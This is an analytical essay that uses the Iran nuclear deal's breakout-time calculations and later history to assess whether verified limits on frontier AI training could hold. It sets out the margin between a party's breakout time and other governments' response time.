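# Breakout time and the limits of verified restraint, in nuclear arms control and in AI

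## What does verified compliance prove, and what does it leave open?

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to get a capability that a limit forbids, counting from the day its leaders decide to break that limit. The term became common in the debate over the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted limits on its uranium programme and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks nuclear sites, in return for sanctions relief. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), Iran had been two or three months away from having enough uranium for a bomb, and the limits extended that to about twelve months. Supporters cited the longer breakout time as a measure of the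 deal's success, while critics complained that it was still too short.

Some researchers now want states to agree on similar limits for artificial intelligence (AI), such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model or a pause in developing more capable models. States have signed no such agreement, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw "little sign" of one in June. Critics of the proposals object, in terms borrowed from the Iran debate, that a developer that has stopped can start again quickly, so a limit that everyone is keeping today may be worth little next month.

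### Complying now, complying later

Debates over a treaty tend to focus on whether it is "verifiable", a word that conflates three questions: whether the state is complying now, whether it will continue to comply, and whether others could act in time if it stopped.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, so it addresses present compliance. It still leaves some doubt, and how much doubt to accept is a political choice. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than a seismologist's judgment. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

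Even the best inspection cannot show what a government will do next year. In January 2019 Iran was fully implementing the JCPOA, and the US director of national intelligence still put its breakout time at about a year. In May it began to exceed the limits in response to the American withdrawal in 2018 and the renewed sanctions. The inspectors had been right in January, but their evidence covered centrifuges and uranium stocks, not whether Tehran would later decide to exceed the limits.

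States write exit terms into their treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed these terms in a range of arms-control and environmental agreements and found that they mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision. Finke recommends a similar clause for an AI agreement, with four months' notice. Finke also assumes, as the more pessimistic case, that the signatories could not switch off each other's AI development, which would leave the great powers complying mostly to protect their reputations. Under such an agreement, a state could pass every inspection, give notice, and be lawfully free of the limit four months later.

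Verification helps others act in time, since they cannot respond to a violation they have not noticed. But Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from cheating than it would lose from the consequences. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, followed the study with an article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Roberts (2001) reconsidered in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. A state may cheat, Iklé wrote, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". He particularly doubted responses that only restore the military balance from before the treaty, under which a state could gain by cheating undetected and would be no worse off than before the treaty if caught.

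Iklé assumes the injured side has enough time to restore the balance. If its response comes too late to do so, the violator gains whether or not anyone detects the violation.

### Breakout time against response time

*Latency* is having the material, equipment and knowledge to build a forbidden capability quickly, without having built it. Every country has a breakout timeline, as the Arms Control Association points out, so latency comes in degrees. A state is *hedging* if it deliberately stays close to a weapon without building one. *Breakout* is abandoning a limit openly or quickly to reach the forbidden capability before others can stop it. *Sneakout* is reaching it through hidden sites or programmes, perhaps while the declared sites stay within their limits.

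Against breakout time stands *response time*: the time others need to detect a breakout, decide what to do and act effectively. The difference between the two is the *margin*:

margin = breakout time − (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

An agreement passes the test if the margin is positive. Where it is negative, a violation can succeed even though everyone sees it.

In a hypothetical case, a state could build a forbidden weapon in 12 months. Its rivals would need 2 months to detect the move, 3 to decide on a response and 4 to carry it out, for a total of 9. The breakout would fail because the rivals would finish responding 3 months before the weapon was ready.

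Now suppose that the agreement lets the state keep more of its equipment, so that it needs only 6 months to build a weapon, and nothing else changes. The inspectors again raise the alarm at the end of month 2, and the rivals settle on a response at the end of month 5. The weapon is ready at the end of month 6, but the response takes effect only at the end of month 9, for a margin of −3 months. Even perfect inspection would not be enough, because the rivals would still need 7 months to decide and act if they detected the violation on the first day.

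Inspectors can shorten only the time it takes to detect a violation. That is worth doing, and NTI's *Eric Brewer on the Iranian Nuclear Program's Entry Into Dangerous New Territory* relays a proposal for daily IAEA visits to Iran's two enrichment sites. The time to decide and act depends on governments, and estimates of it vary widely with the response being considered. During the Iran talks, Michael Hayden (a former CIA director), Olli Heinonen (a former deputy head of the IAEA) and Ray Takeyh of the Council on Foreign Relations argued in the *Washington Post* that a year might be too short to respond. The Tower's *One Year Not Enough Time To Respond to Iranian Nuclear Violations* reported their op-ed, and Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* reprints it. They expected American agencies to take months to validate the evidence, and the IAEA to take months more to argue with Iran over access. The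 Security Council would then quarrel for a few months, and only after that would new sanctions begin to hurt.

Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, took nearly the opposite view in the same period, arguing that there was little practical difference between 6, 12 and 24 months of breakout time because the United States could launch air strikes within days. Both positions can be right about timing, since sanctions are slow and bombing is fast. They differ on whether anyone would bomb, and the op-ed noted that the United States had until then never used force over an arms-control violation. An estimate of response time is therefore partly a forecast of political will, which makes the margin between breakout time and response time uncertain however carefully someone has calculated the breakout time.

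Breakout time measures technical capacity, not intent, according to the Arms Control Association, so a short breakout time does not mean that a breakout is coming. Crisis Group observed that Iran's nominal breakout time had been under six months for about four years before the deal, and Iran did not dash for a bomb. *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril* (Brewer, 2026) notes that even when Iran probably had most reason to use its latency, building a weapon could have brought on the attack it hoped to avoid.

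### What the limits act on

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235. Operators feed uranium, as a gas, through centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the two isotopes by weight. The JCPOA limited Iran to 3.67 per cent. Weapons-grade material is around 90 per cent, and the IAEA's measure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

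Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring waste, centrifuges must remove about 810 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 per cent uranium-235, another 155 or so to reach 20 per cent, and only 27 more to reach 90 per cent. A stock at 20 per cent worries inspectors so much because, by the Arms Control Association's figure, producing it takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. A state with enough weapons-grade uranium must still make it into a metal core and build the rest of the device, but "breakout time" for Iran usually covers only the time needed to produce the uranium.

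Each AI model discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, and comparatively short code that uses them. Developers produce the weights by *training*, in which chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the numbers step by step to improve the model's outputs. Training a *frontier* model, one of the most capable in existence, takes many thousands of specialised chips. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) lists a developer's uses of compute as research that trains stronger models, research that makes models safer, and *inference*, the running of a finished model for customers. All of these use the same chips, so a data centre that serves customers during a pause is still powered, staffed and available for training when the pause ends.

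After training, a model's weights are a file that the developer can copy, lock away, or load onto other chips years later. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private and answer requests from their own servers. Other developers publish their weights and cannot take them back. A country that has dismantled a centrifuge hall has to rebuild or reinstall the machines before it can enrich uranium, but a developer that has stopped using a model only has to load it again.

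AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute, and inspectors cannot count algorithms. If only one is limited, progress can continue through the other. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would restrict some research as well as hardware.

### The sceptical argument about AI

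The objection to verified limits on AI is easier to judge as a set of premises:

1. A limit on AI leaves the means of resuming in place: the chips, the staff and what they know, and the weights of models already trained.
2. Resuming is fast, because much of what it takes is software that the developer already has.
3. Response is slow. Other governments must notice, agree on something and then do it.
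4. Moving first pays. Whoever resumes first gains an advantage that the others cannot later undo.
5. So restraint on AI is fragile, even when inspectors have verified it.

Premises 1 to 3 amount to the claim that the margin is negative. Premise 4 gives even governments that would rather keep the agreement a motive to leave, since each has to worry that the other will leave first. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, in which a party cannot credibly promise not to use a future advantage, even if it means the promise now. The conclusion is only that the agreement is fragile, which is weaker than predicting that it will collapse. Iran's years of short breakout times are a reason not to read more into it.

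Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he dismissed a safety treaty between the United States and China, arguing that breakout is "too easy". He compared it with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a crash programme to build more would have changed little. If both had gone down to zero, a crash programme would have threatened everyone. He thought an AI agreement would resemble the second case, because a lead of months might be decisive.

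In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026), Muhammad Amir writes that a freeze fails as soon as one party suspects defection. He wants governments to turn instead to rules that each has its own reason to keep, such as human control over lethal force.

Others accept much of the argument but still want an agreement. The 2025 draft treaty accepts much of premise 2, warning that AI able to automate AI research could find algorithms that make up for missing hardware. *AI Breakout Time* raises a similar concern about models that already exist, and proposes setting the limit low enough that a violator would need two to three years. Gan, an economist, argues that an agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and treats the length of that time as something to calculate. That time may be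 long enough. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about a span of months, and it is untested because nobody has yet tried to resume after a verified pause.

Premise 4 looks to me like the weakest supported of the four, though a great deal hangs on it.

 

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) to let its owner disarm even a nuclear power. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two reasons to doubt this: a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack on its arsenal would probably leave it dozens of warheads to retaliate with. Daley argues that if premise 4 is true, a government that expects a lasting monopoly from a small lead has no reason to accept monitoring, so the leader would probably never sign. Reciprocal warning appeals to both sides only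 if neither expects a small lead to bring a lasting monopoly.

People often conflate this argument with a separate complaint, that violations of an AI limit are hard to see. Amir, for example, combines his point about suspicion with the claim that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. That claim is about sneakout, and better monitoring could answer it. Daley thinks monitoring has a fair chance for now, because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

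The argument from fragility holds even with the best possible monitoring. Suppose every government learned of a restart within the hour, but the violator needed six weeks to reach the forbidden model and an effective response took six months. The violator would have the model about four and a half months before the response took effect.

Monitoring still affects the margin because it determines when the alarm comes. If inspectors detect a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning", in Daley's words. He wants checks during training, which would shorten the time to detect a violation, and consequences that the parties have agreed in advance, which would shorten the time to decide on a response.

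## How is a breakout time calculated?

Iran's breakout time is the amount of enrichment that one bomb requires divided by the amount that its centrifuges can do in a year. The calculation gives two to three months before the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013, and a year under the 2015 deal. People argued about the inputs and about whether the result measured anything that mattered.

### What one bomb requires

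The size of "a bomb's worth" comes from the IAEA's *significant quantity*, which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". For highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment.

The IAEA's "significant quantity" is an inspection convention, though many writers mistake it for the least material a bomb can contain. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that inspectors use it to decide how often to visit a site, so that nobody can divert that much between visits. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, and if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Breakout estimates use the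 IAEA's figure for uranium, so a state that could build a bomb with less would finish sooner than estimated.

Analysts measure the effort of enrichment in *separative work units* (SWU). The number of SWU needed depends on how much enriched uranium the operator wants, how far the operator has to enrich it, and how much uranium-235 stays in the waste. Analysts rate a centrifuge by the SWU it delivers in a year. Iran's first-generation machine, the IR-1, delivers about one, and its successors, the IR-2m and IR-4, deliver an estimated three to five.

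*Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (Henderson, 2021) gives figures from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. Producing one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 170 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium, 63 from uranium at 3.67 per cent, and 18 from uranium at 19.75 per cent. So a state that already holds 3.67 per cent material has done nearly two-thirds of the work.

A bomb therefore needs about 5,000 SWU if enrichment starts from natural uranium. Heinonen and Henderson (2015) use the same round figure in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, and put a large power reactor's yearly fuel at 120,000 SWU. A plant built to supply one such reactor could make enough enriched uranium for a bomb about every two weeks, so negotiators could not allow Iran a commercial-scale enrichment industry and also get a long breakout time.

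### From the deal's limits to a year

*Annex I*, the technical part of the JCPOA (published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS), capped each input to the calculation. For ten years Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, all at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. For fifteen years it could not enrich above 3.67 per cent, or hold more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas fed into centrifuges) at that level. Uranium in other chemical forms counted towards the 300 kilograms, and Iran had to dilute any surplus or exchange it abroad for natural uranium.

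The surplus centrifuges went into storage at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring, and Iran could take one out only to replace a machine that had failed. At Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, it could keep 1,044 IR-1s but could not enrich uranium for fifteen years. Inspectors could ask for daily access to Natanz. They would also monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its stock of key centrifuge parts for 20. To limit its access to plutonium, the alternative bomb material, Iran agreed to rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak to a design that would produce little plutonium, and to do no work on extracting plutonium from spent fuel for fifteen years.

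Henderson's rates can be used to convert these limits roughly into months, though the result is a simplified illustration and not an official estimate. Making 28 kilograms of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,700 SWU. American officials assumed that an IR-1 delivers 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them deliver between 4,550 and 5,060 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium alone, Iran would need eleven to twelve and a half months.

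The permitted stock gives Iran a small head start. Three hundred kilograms of the gas contain about 200 kilograms of uranium, which Iran could enrich further to get roughly a quarter of the material for a bomb. Starting with this stock cuts the total work to about 3,900 SWU and the time to nine or ten months. Iran would also need time to rearrange machines set up to make reactor fuel, and some would break. *Coming Up Short*, a blog post with a simple month-by-month model, estimates about nine months of enrichment, or closer to a year with a rough allowance for the rearranging.

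The same method accounts for the official 2013 estimate of two to three months. Iran then had about 10,000 IR-1s running and, by the Arms Control Association's count, enough low-enriched uranium for half a dozen bombs. Enriching 3.67 per cent material for one bomb takes about 1,760 SWU, which those machines could deliver in a little over two months. Iran also held nearly a bomb's worth of 20 per cent material, which needed much less further enrichment work, so the official estimate presumably included some time for preparation.

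The cap on the uranium stock mattered as much as the cap on centrifuges. With 5,060 IR-1s and unlimited 3.67 per cent uranium, Iran would have needed only about four months by this calculation. Halving the number of centrifuges without capping the stock would have added two months. The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, repeated their phrase when it attacked the one-year figure a few months before the deal.

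### How far the answer moves

The breakout time depends on its inputs, several of which were in dispute. The simplest example is the output of an IR-1 centrifuge. The months in this table are calculated as above, with the 300-kilogram stock and no allowance for preparation.

| SWU per IR-1 per year | Who used the figure | Months to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Iran, in the negotiations | 14 |
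| 0.9 | American officials, low end | 10 |
| 1.0 | American officials, high end | 9 |
| 1.3 | Ali Akbar Salehi, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, 2014 | 7 |

Salehi said that the machines yielded "less than 2 SWUs". Heinonen and Henderson took him to be counting in kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which works out at about 1.3 SWUs when counted in kilograms of uranium. On that basis they put Iran's real breakout time at seven or eight months. Oddly, Tehran's negotiators claimed half the output that Salehi, Iran's own atomic energy chief, had mentioned in public, but a low figure helped Iran argue for keeping more machines.

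Richard Nephew, a former member of the American negotiating team, thought the worry was exaggerated. In Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, written during the talks, he argued that one SWU matched eight years of operating history. He reasoned that Iran had wanted to build up a large stock as fast as it could, so it had no reason to run its machines below capacity. The Arms Control Association also considers the IR-1's output fairly well established, and cites a *New York Times* report that the United States kept its own IR-1s for testing. The output of newer models is much less certain.

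The objection about stored centrifuges was harder to dismiss. The twelve-month estimate assumed, among other things, that Iran would leave its IR-2m centrifuges in storage, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). If Iran put them back into use, which the Institute thought likely in a breakout, the time would fall to seven months. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, had called it "laughable" to suppose that a state racing for a bomb would leave thousands of spare centrifuges in storage.

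Nephew agreed that Iran would use its spare centrifuges but said it could not install them quickly. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 the next year, and carelessly installed machines tend to break. Inspectors would also notice the work. He also thought that destroying the spares would backfire, because Iran would then demand factories to make replacements, and legitimate production would make a secret programme harder to detect.

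Salehi claimed in 2016 that Iran could restore its old capacity in 45 days, which would have meant installing more than 10,000 centrifuges. Heinonen found this plausible in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, because the pipes and electronics were in storage along with the centrifuges. By the figures in *Coming Up Short*, Iran installed around 1,000 centrifuges a month in 2025, about twice the pace Nephew cited but far below what Salehi's claim required. However, putting machines back in their old places may be faster than installing new ones.

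Heinonen also calculated that if Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew past the limit by about 100 kilograms a month, the one-year breakout time would fall to six months within a few months, even with no additional centrifuges. The Foreign Policy Research Institute had warned of the same weakness. Iran can comply with a cap on centrifuges by doing nothing, but to stay under a cap on the stock it must keep handing over or diluting the uranium it enriches. It could stop, blame a faulty conversion plant, and be well over the limit before anyone was sure of its intentions.

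The deal's timetable also changed the inputs. Under a confidential long-term plan obtained by the Associated Press, Iran would start replacing its IR-1s with IR-2m or IR-4 machines in year 11. The Institute calculated that the machines planned for the end of year 13 would have a total capacity of about 14,600 SWU a year, roughly three times the starting capacity. It divided the initial breakout time of twelve months by three to get four months, down from its estimate of six a year earlier. It cautioned that this simple scaling may give too short a time.

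Heinonen, commenting on the same leaked plan, wrote of "a few weeks or less". The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* had said that the limits for years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall capacity the same. The plan's text supports the Institute, because it has capacity rising at a steady rate through those three years. But the 300-kilogram limit would have stayed in force until year 15, and it is hard to get from four months to a few weeks under that limit.

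*Coming Up Short* gives a more recent comparison, which keeps the JCPOA's limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium but assumes that Iran adds centrifuges at its 2025 pace, each delivering about 6 SWU per year. Breakout time falls from about a year to four or five months. If Iran starts with no centrifuges or enriched uranium, breakout still takes only six or seven months, because the new machines soon contribute more than the machines and uranium the JCPOA allowed. These estimates assume that Iran still has centrifuges to install or factories to make them, and outsiders do not know whether it does after the damage to those factories.

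### What the figure leaves out

The calculation ends when Iran has enough enriched gas. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) estimates that turning the gas into a weapon that a missile could carry would take another 6 to 18 months. Former American officials have put this at about a year, and according to the Arms Control Association, an Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 suggested about two years in total from a decision to build. Henderson notes that other analysts suspect Iran has already done most of the preparatory work. The IAEA's planning figure for turning highly enriched uranium compounds into metal parts is only one to three weeks, but it assumes that the factories exist and that the rest of the device is finished and tested.

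The estimates range from weeks to two years because nobody outside Iran knows how much of the work is done. This uncertainty is also a practical reason to measure the uranium stage. Enrichment takes place in large plants that inspectors visit, so estimates can use their counts. The later steps need much less space, and the Arms Control Association concedes that Iran could hide them more easily.

One bomb is also an odd target, because Iran would need at least two bombs' worth of material to test a device and have one left. That doubles the time, and a small arsenal would take several times as long. If Iran skipped the test, it would be relying on a single weapon that might not work, and it would have every reason to expect an attack before it could build another. Nephew, who defended the metric, thought a state would have to be "mad" to risk air strikes for a single weapon.

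A breakout time covers only known plants, so a year's breakout time at Natanz does not measure how long Iran would need at a secret one. American intelligence agencies judged that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use a secret site than the ones under inspection, and Iran had built both Natanz and Fordow in secret. The JCPOA dealt with secret sites through inspections. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access, the deal's joint commission had 7 more to advise on a solution, and Iran had 3 to carry it out, for a total of 24 days.

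The Arms Control Association also worries about the consequences of forgetting that breakout time does not measure intent. If officials treat the moment when Iran has 25 kilograms as the deadline for stopping it, a short breakout time becomes an argument for bombing, and bombing may persuade Iran that it needs a nuclear weapon.

### Was it a useful measure?

Crisis Group and the Arms Control Association thought the breakout figure made Iran look more dangerous than it was, because the public heard "two months from a bomb" where analysts meant two months from having enough material for one untested device. Crisis Group added that experts with identical data calculated different times because they disagreed about efficiency, losses and how quickly centrifuges could be rearranged. For example, an earlier estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, cited by the Foreign Policy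 Research Institute, was that 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 500 kilograms of low-enriched uranium would also give a breakout time of one year, although the deal's limits on both were lower.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the figure made the deal look better than it was. It distinguished *nominal* breakout time, the result of the division, from *effective* breakout time, how long Iran would need to be reasonably sure of a usable weapon. By the effective measure, it argued, Iran was never eight weeks away, so the Obama administration was not under the pressure it claimed and could have held out for stricter terms. It also argued that a breakout at Natanz would invite bombing that could destroy the plant, so the real danger was a move to Fordow, which was deep enough underground to survive at least an Israeli strike. The final deal partly addressed this concern by ending enrichment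 at Fordow for fifteen years, although it left about 1,000 centrifuges there.

Nephew conceded much of this, calling the usual scenario an over-simplification, but he valued breakout time as a number for comparing one arrangement with another. After the deal, in Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*, he compared a breakout time of a year or more for a decade under the deal with two to three months without an agreement.

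Most of the objections matter less for that narrower use. The deal did not shorten the time Iran needed to build a device, so leaving that time out of both sides of the comparison does little harm. An error in the IR-1's output would likewise shift both figures in the same direction. The objection about stored machines is more serious because it applies only to the deal's side. Without a deal, those centrifuges were already in place. Counting the IR-2ms, the Institute's seven months is still two or three times as long as the time before the deal, but well short of the year that officials promised. A comparison of declared sites also leaves out secret ones, where the deal's benefit came from inspection.

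### Why a year?

Negotiators started with a target breakout time of one year and worked out how many centrifuges and how much enriched uranium Iran could keep. The United States originally proposed 1,500 centrifuges. When Iran insisted on keeping several thousand, the American side could still reach twelve months by cutting the permitted stockpile, and Heinonen writes that the 300-kilogram limit came from such a calculation. He and Henderson had wanted the deal to cap total output at 5,000 SWU a year, because limiting the number of centrifuges achieves little if the centrifuges improve.

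The choice of a year was partly political. Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms control policy in Obama's first term, said the administration needed that figure to sell the deal to Congress and American allies. The official reason, according to Heinonen and Henderson, was that a year would leave enough time to detect a violation and take diplomatic or military action. They expected it would take several months just to establish a violation, much as Heinonen and his co-authors had argued in the *Washington Post*.

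David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, said the extra months were needed because a short breakout time would leave military intervention as the only available response. The Foreign Policy Research Institute answered that a government already racing for a bomb would not be open to persuasion, and that the United States or Israel needed no more than a few weeks to bomb the enrichment plants. It also suggested that Iran might be less likely to start if it knew that Washington would only have time to respond by bombing. Enrichment calculations cannot settle this dispute or show that twelve months is the right threshold. American officials chose a year because they judged that governments would need about that long to try something other than air strikes.

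## Did the one-year margin work in Iran?

Negotiators chose a one-year breakout time so that other governments would have most of a year to stop Iran if it broke the limits. That emergency never arose. The deal took effect in January 2016, and the United States was the first party to leave it, when President Trump withdrew in May 2018 "despite Iran's compliance", according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). The association campaigns for arms control, but American intelligence agencies also judged, eight months after the withdrawal, that Iran was still keeping the limits.

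The breakout calculation could not have predicted that the United States would leave, because it assumes that only Iran might. A president could withdraw the sanctions relief, which was the American side of the deal, by signing an order. The negotiators had built a year's delay into Iran's side but nothing comparable into the American side.

### From a year to a week

Iran waited a year before it responded, then broke the limits in announced steps. IAEA inspectors verified the first excesses in July 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Iran exceeded the cap on its uranium stock, then the 3.67 per cent enrichment ceiling, and by April 2021 was enriching to 60 per cent. In February 2021 it also ended the extra monitoring that the deal required, which left the IAEA with its ordinary safeguards inspections. Since then, inspectors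 have not seen the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives no figure for how many centrifuges Iran has.

American officials' estimates of how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb fell sharply. The State Department and Defense Intelligence Agency figures below come from the Congressional Research Service, and Blinken's from Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026).

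| Date | Who gave the estimate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Director of national intelligence | About a year |
| March 2022 | A State Department official | As little as a week |
| March 2023 | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 10 to 15 days |
| July 2024 | Antony Blinken, secretary of state | One to two weeks |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than a week |

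The estimates barely changed after 2022, although Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium grew for most of that time. Once Iran held enough of it for one bomb, it could use additional uranium to make more bombs, but this did little to speed up the first.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, nearly fifty times what the deal allowed. That included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten bombs' worth at 25 kilograms each. Enriching one bomb's worth from 60 to 90 per cent takes less than 100 SWU by the standard enrichment formula, compared with about 4,700 starting from natural uranium.

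When the negotiations ended in 2015, American intelligence agencies thought that the weapon work other than producing the uranium would also take about a year, and that Iran could do it while it enriched, so a finished weapon was about a year away. In April 2022 a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that this other work would still take about a year. The time needed to build a weapon had therefore hardly changed, while the time needed to produce the uranium for it had fallen by about 98 per cent. Other estimates of the time to a weapon were shorter. Milley spoke in 2023 of "several months", and the Arms Control Association thought that before June 2025 Iran could probably have built warheads within six months.

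The change mattered mainly because it gave inspectors less time to detect a breakout. Under the deal, they would have had about a year to catch one at the declared plants. By 2022 they might have had a week, after which only the stages of building a weapon that are easier to hide would have remained.

Thirty-two months passed between the first verified breach of the deal's limits and the State Department's estimate that Iran's breakout time was down to a week. Inspectors reported what Iran was doing, so other governments had much longer than the planned year to respond. Extra time helps only if governments can agree on an effective response, and neither sanctions nor the later talks on restoring the deal brought Iran back within the limits.

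### A short breakout time as a reason for attack

A state that hedges hopes its enemies will hold back for fear of pushing it into building a bomb. Eric Brewer, a former American counterproliferation official, finds that this worked for Iran for about six months. In November 2023 and March 2024 the United States held off on censuring Iran at the IAEA's board, partly because it feared Iran would expand its programme in response. Iranian officials had begun to say publicly that they could build a bomb. In April 2024, when an Israeli attack was expected, the general in charge of guarding Iran's nuclear sites warned that Iran might rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel struck them.

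Israel struck air defences near one of the sites that month, and in October it destroyed Iran's best air-defence systems. By then it had killed Hezbollah's leadership and destroyed most of the group's rockets, which Iran had counted on for retaliation. Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats that autumn, and Brewer infers that they had come to see the threats as likely to provoke an attack.

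Meanwhile, Iranian scientists had quietly started computer modelling, metallurgy and explosives work that would be useful for a weapon. American officials did not regard this as a renewed weapons programme, but by July 2024 the intelligence agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Around the end of that year, Iran reportedly began to look at cruder designs that could be built faster. Brewer considers this research a key factor in Israel's decision to attack.

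Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States hit three nuclear sites there on 22 June. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, while the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, according to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. These positions are compatible because the attackers objected to what Iran could do. American intelligence agencies had judged that year that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Even Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, defended the attack by saying that a bomb might be a year or a few months away.

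Still, a short breakout time cannot fully explain the attacks, since Iran had been within about two weeks of a bomb's worth of uranium for three years before anyone bombed its enrichment plants. In 2013 it was within two or three months, and nobody attacked then either. Brewer attributes Israel's restraint in 2024 mostly to American opposition, which ended with the change of administration. He also thinks good intelligence made Israel confident that it could detect a dash for a bomb in time to stop it. Iran's programme had become advanced enough to alarm its enemies, but its defences were too weak to deter them.

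That outcome counts against some of the academic optimism about latency. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues that a state can deter attack without a bomb if it can make the material, has a lot at stake and is not clearly building a weapon. In Brewer's reading, Iran met all three conditions and its enemies attacked anyway. Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, had predicted trouble for states as advanced as Iran because they can easily threaten to build a bomb but struggle to convince anyone that they will refrain if others meet their demands.

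In February 2026 an American official again cited a very short breakout time. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said that Iran was "probably a week away" from bomb-making material, DW reported. Iran's known enrichment plants had by then been out of action for eight months, and most of its 60 per cent uranium was probably buried in tunnels at Isfahan. The one-week estimate had assumed working centrifuges and accessible uranium. Shawn Rostker of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told PolitiFact that such timelines were "murky and highly assumption-based". The Arms Control Association judged that a weapon would have taken Iran longer than before the June strikes and saw no evidence of attempts to dig up the uranium. However, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance in satellite images and asked to inspect, but Iran refused.

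The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, two days after talks at which the Omani mediator reported substantial progress. One of their stated aims was to destroy Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?*, while Brewer describes an attempt to bring down the government. The nuclear programme was thus one motive among several, and the case for linking this war to breakout time is weaker than for the first.

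### What the bombing did to the margin

The strikes of 2025 lengthened Iran's breakout time but made a breakout harder to detect. They destroyed one of the three enrichment plants known to be operating and at least badly damaged the other two. Before the strikes, inspectors had visited all the declared sites and verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 set out how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled it in November, on the day the IAEA's board demanded an account of the uranium.

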